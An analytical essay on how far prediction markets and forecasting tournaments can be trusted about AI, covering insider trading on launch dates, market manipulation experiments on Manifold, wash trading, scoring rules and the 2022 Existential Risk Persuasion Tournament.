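Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has said it is "cool" that his site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). This incentive can be useful, because everyone else can then learn from the price something a company was keeping secret.

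People watching a market's price may not learn what insiders know very early, because an insider does best to buy quietly or at the last moment. Before the American strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, one account placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike by that date. The account made about $553,000, and anyone watching the price got about an hour's warning.

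Fan and colleagues tested this more widely, using 9.3 million trades on geopolitical questions. A small group of large accounts made most of the profit from betting on when events would happen. But after accounting for the current price, the researchers found that no group's trades helped predict whether an event would happen within days. AI launches may be different, since hundreds of people at a company can know the date weeks ahead. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a market with insiders gives outsiders useful notice.

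Insiders who make these bets may also be breaching a duty to their employers. American law on prediction market contracts doesn't forbid people to trade on what they know. A farmer, for example, can bet on grain prices after looking at his own crop. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) explains that the charges against the Google engineer rest on his alleged use of information "in breach of a duty" to his employer. Most people who know something important about an unreleased AI model have signed a confidentiality agreement, so most of the best-informed bets on AI would be breaches.

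Other traders pay for the insiders' profits, and if they lose too often they leave. Suppose a dealer offers to buy and sell Yes shares in events that each have a 20% chance of happening. Insiders know the answer and always trade on the right side, while ordinary customers buy and sell equally often. The dealer can't tell them apart. If half the customers are insiders, then out of 1,000 customers, 150 will want to buy shares in events that will happen (100 insiders and 50 others), and 200 will want to buy shares in events that won't (all of them ordinary customers). A share that someone wants to buy therefore has a 150 in 350 chance of paying out, and the dealer has to charge 43 cents to break even:

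| Insiders among the customers | Dealer sells Yes at | Dealer buys Yes at | Ordinary buyer's average loss per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 cents | 20 cents | nothing |
| 10% | 23 cents | 17 cents | 3 cents |
| 50% | 43 cents | 8 cents | 23 cents |

When many traders are insiders, an observer can learn a lot from a single purchase, because it moves the price from 20 cents to 43. But few ordinary customers will pay 43 cents for something worth 20. As they leave, the share of insiders rises and the dealer has to widen the gap again, until hardly anyone trades and observers learn nothing from the price. Dubach quotes the economist Eric Zitzewitz as saying that prediction markets "require loads of uninformed investors to function".

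Some people stay and copy the insiders instead. Allyn reports that before Google published its search rankings, Discord users were telling one another to check AlphaRaccoon's account before betting. Dubach describes a program that reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 by following suspicious bets on the capture of Venezuela's president. Copying spreads an insider's information faster, but it also makes impersonating an insider profitable. Someone could place a large bet from a new account, wait for the copiers to push the price up, and sell to them. As more people look for clusters of new accounts, those clusters will become weaker evidence of insider trading.

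In March 2026, Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and against betting by people who can influence the outcome (Roberts, 2026, *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*). The last rule matters for AI safety as well as fairness, because a manager who has bet that a model will be released by the end of the month has a reason to cut its testing short. But if employees obey the rules, prices on AI launches will mostly reflect what outsiders can work out, and a quiet market will no longer be evidence that nothing is about to happen.

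### Dates and rankings rather than dangers

Even a price set entirely by insiders is evidence only about the question in the contract. Struct gives the rules of one Polymarket contract on Gemini 3.0. Google had to make the model publicly accessible, at least in an open beta, and the model had to have the right name or be a clear successor to Gemini 2.0. Nothing in the rules depended on what the model could do, so Google engineers who knew the launch date would have placed the same bet whether they thought the model was disappointing or dangerous.

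Other contracts pay out according to which company leads a public ranking of chatbots on a given date. These reveal a little more about capability, but bettors are trying to predict the ranking, whether or not it measures anything useful.

Prediction markets seldom cover AI risk, partly because it is hard to write a rule for settling such questions. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer when a question ends, anyone can dispute it, and holders of a particular digital token vote on the disputes. This works well enough for a launch date, but it would work badly for a question such as whether AI caused a financial crash, because informed people could disagree about the answer for years. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct, a problem Caplan tried to get around by paying Yudkowsky in advance.

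A single contract on a launch can also be misread, because its price depends on both whether traders expect the launch and when. A week before the strike on Iran, a contract on a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents, one on a strike by March 31 cost 63 cents, and one on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year, which the February price alone would not reveal. If one came that year, they gave it about a 27% chance (20/75) of coming by the end of February. Learning what traders think about an AI launch likewise requires comparing several deadlines.

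Polymarket has advertised that its prices are 90.4% accurate a month before a question ends, where "accurate" means on the correct side of 50%. That figure is a poor measure of how well the prices warn of events. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of Polymarket's Yes/No markets end in No, so a site that priced everything at 10 cents would be 74% accurate without predicting any event. They looked instead at 208 geopolitical events that did happen, and found that prices had correctly predicted 56% of them a day before the first news report. Prices correctly predicted all 51 of the central-bank decisions they checked, which were scheduled in advance.

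An unexpected AI breakthrough or accident is probably more like the geopolitical events than the central-bank decisions, so a low market price the day before would be only modest evidence that it wasn't coming.

### How to move a price for a dollar

A market can also mislead because someone has pushed the price. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how long a false price lasts on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency they could convert into charity donations at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets, many of them about AI, to have their prices pushed up by five percentage points, pushed down by five, or left alone.

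Moving a forecast on Manifold was very cheap. Customers there trade with the site rather than with each other. In a typical market, the site holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of the two numbers constant. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 of each, so the product is a million and the price is 50%. If a customer spends 106 units ($1.06) on Yes, the site turns the money into 106 new pairs of shares, then hands over Yes shares until the product is a million again. That leaves about 904 Yes and 1,106 No. The price of Yes is the No shares' fraction of the pool, 1,106 out of 2,010, so the customer has raised it by five points to 55%. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a five-point move would have cost more than $2.

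Since they pushed some prices up and others down, the two groups began about ten points further apart than they would otherwise have been:

| Time after the bets | Gap that remained | Share of the manipulation undone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the manipulation's effect on prices remained after two months. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, but even in the busiest ones the effect was still visible after a week.

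The markets were small, averaging 27 traders each, and people may care less about winning donations than money. So Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. They moved each price by four points, which cost about $16 on average. Prices seemed to recover somewhat faster, but the manipulation was still visible six days later, when the main records ended.

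A well-known laboratory experiment from 2006 suggested that manipulating a market doesn't work. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter set up small markets and gave some traders an extra reward for raising the price. Prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators, because the other traders allowed for the bias when deciding which offers to accept.

The two results are compatible. In the laboratory, the other traders had their own information about the answer, and they could correct for the manipulators' bias because all the manipulators wanted the price to go up. A Manifold user who saw a price move from 40% to 45% didn't know that anyone had tampered with it, and might reasonably have thought that the buyer knew something, since a five-point move is small enough to look plausible. Manipulation probably fails when other traders have a firm opinion of their own, and lasts when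 they rely on the price to form one. Many people rely on other people's forecasts for questions about AI ten years from now.

Prices on real-money AI contracts are harder to move than prices on Manifold, but some of these contracts still have little trading. The Gemini 3.0 contract had 271 traders and $106,000 of trading. AlphaRaccoon's profit on the timing of Gemini was larger than all the trading in that contract, so at least part of it must have come from other contracts. A company that wanted to appear likely to win the race for the next model could move the price in a market of this size for less than the cost of an ordinary advertisement, although it would risk prosecution.

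### Trading volume that isn't real

Readers often judge whether a market is thin by its trading volume, but people can inflate volume through *wash trading*, which means trading with themselves or an accomplice. Wash trading has been attractive on Polymarket because the site charged no fees and many users expected it to reward active accounts with a new digital currency.

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for groups of accounts that kept opening and closing positions and dealt almost entirely with other accounts that did the same. By their estimate, such trading reached nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and was back at about 20% that October. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had earlier estimated that about a third of the trading on the 2024 presidential election was fake, Fortune (2024) reported.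 *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) arrives at a far lower figure by counting only the most obvious cases, in which an account trades with itself or two accounts quickly trade back and forth:

| Estimate | Markets covered | Share of trading flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chaos Labs | 2024 presidential election | about 33% |
| Sirolly and colleagues | all of Polymarket, November 2022 to October 2025 | nearly 25% |
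| Fan and colleagues | geopolitical questions, to September 2026 | 13.8% |
| *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* | 600 markets | 0.97% in the typical market |

The lowest figure is meant as a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the others. The rates also vary a lot by subject. Sirolly and colleagues flagged 45% of the trading on sport but only 3% of that on crypto. None of these studies gives a separate figure for AI.

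Wash trading, in which someone buys from himself, makes a thin market look busy. A reader who takes $106,000 of trading as a sign that many people have examined the question may be counting the same money several times. The number of traders isn't much more reliable, since one person can run dozens of accounts. Wash trading doesn't necessarily make the price wrong, because someone who buys from himself at 30 cents when the price is already 30 cents doesn't change the forecast.

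### Scores in place of money

Forecasting tournaments and sites such as Metaculus avoid some of these problems by recording predictions from named or long-standing forecasters and scoring them later. The forecasters have their reputations at stake, and sometimes a prize.

A good scoring rule gives people no reason to report anything except what they believe. Such a rule is called *proper*. One example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. If someone believes the chance is *q* and reports *r*, the average penalty they expect is

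*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²

which is lowest when *r* equals *q*. Someone who believes in a 30% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.25 if they say either 10% or 50%. Without the squares the rule would encourage exaggeration. The same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 30% and only 0.30 for claiming that the event was impossible.

The rule fails for extinction, because nobody is left to calculate the penalty if it happens. The first half of the formula disappears, leaving an expected penalty of (1 − *q*)*r*², which is lowest when *r* is zero. Someone who cared only about the score would therefore report a 0% chance of extinction, even if they thought it was 50%. A forecaster who reports 10% is either being honest for its own sake or trying to influence the audience, and an observer can't tell which from the score.

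The Brier score also gives forecasters little incentive to report their true beliefs about very unlikely events. A person who believes a disaster has a 1% chance could report 0.1% to look sensible, and their expected penalty would rise by less than 0.0001. The logarithmic score, which Fan and colleagues use, penalizes this more heavily, but it doesn't fix the incentives for forecasts of extinction either.

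*Reciprocal scoring* is an attempt to get around the problem by rewarding forecasters for predicting what another well-informed group will say, which organisers can check within weeks. It works if both groups think the best way to guess the other's answer is to look for the truth. But if a forecaster knows something the other group doesn't, she will score better by leaving it out of her forecast.

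### What forecasters said about AI in 2022

The most useful record so far comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term forecasting questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages over several months and had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another.

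Both groups badly underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what then happened on three tests of AI models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
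| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast all four outcomes better than the superforecasters did, but the outcomes weren't independent. Language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected, and this affected all four. Treated as a single surprise, the outcomes are about 3 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', so an observer who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress should now be 75% confident in the experts. If the outcomes had been independent, the ratio would be about 65 and the observer's confidence 98%.

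The experts' advantage also didn't extend to other subjects. On the 38 questions resolved by the time of the report, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50. Someone who assumed that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue, would have done as well as the typical participant. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which is also why Polymarket's accuracy looks so good.

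The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so outsiders can't use that accuracy to decide whose risk estimates to trust. The superforecasters were much less worried about extinction than the AI experts were. Their poor results on AI progress are some reason to discount their lower estimates, but they could be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it.

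More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even the experts' figure is probably too low, since both groups underestimated AI progress on the shorter-term questions.

### Whether forecasters copy one another

A site that publishes the median of its users' forecasts makes it easy for the next user to copy it, which is usually sensible for an individual. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant, who would have scored better by copying it. Even a proper scoring rule, which rewards people for reporting what they believe, rewards copying, because someone who trusts the median more than their own judgement believes the median.

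When forecasters move towards a published median, the result is milder than the information cascades that can form among investors, because forecasters can move part of the way instead of choosing all or nothing. Suppose the published median is 10%, and news about a new model convinces every forecaster that 30% would be right. If each of them reports a figure halfway between their own view and the last published median, the median will be 20% after the first update, 25% after the second and 27.5% after the third. It approaches 30%, but on a subject that changes as fast as AI it could be out of date most of the time.

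Copying also makes forecasters seem to agree more than they do. Suppose their private views range from 5% to 60% and the published median is 20%. If each forecaster reports the midpoint between their own view and that median, the reports will range only from 12.5% to 40%.

There is some indirect evidence that Manifold traders copy forecasts from Metaculus. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, 47% of the effect of manipulating a Manifold price was gone after a week when Metaculus had the same question, compared with 23% when it didn't. The most likely explanation is that traders looked at the Metaculus forecast and bet against the false price, though the difference could conceivably be due to chance, and questions that appear on both sites may simply be more popular. Copying makes Manifold harder to manipulate, but it also makes agreement between the two sites weak confirmation of either, since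 a matching forecast may not be independent.

The 2022 tournament is evidence that forecasters don't simply copy one another. Its participants spent months reading one another's arguments, yet the experts still gave the AI outcomes well over twice the probability that the superforecasters did. People within each group may have moved closer together.

In November 2025 the institute began a panel of 339 experts on AI, economics and policy, who answer questions roughly once a month (Forecasting Research Institute (2025)). Because the same people answer repeatedly, copying is easier to detect. Experts who have seen the previous median are probably following one another if their forecasts drift towards it in months when little has happened in AI. If they change their forecasts only after a new model or a surprising result, and those who know the subject best do so first, the forecasts are more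 informative than the published median alone would suggest.
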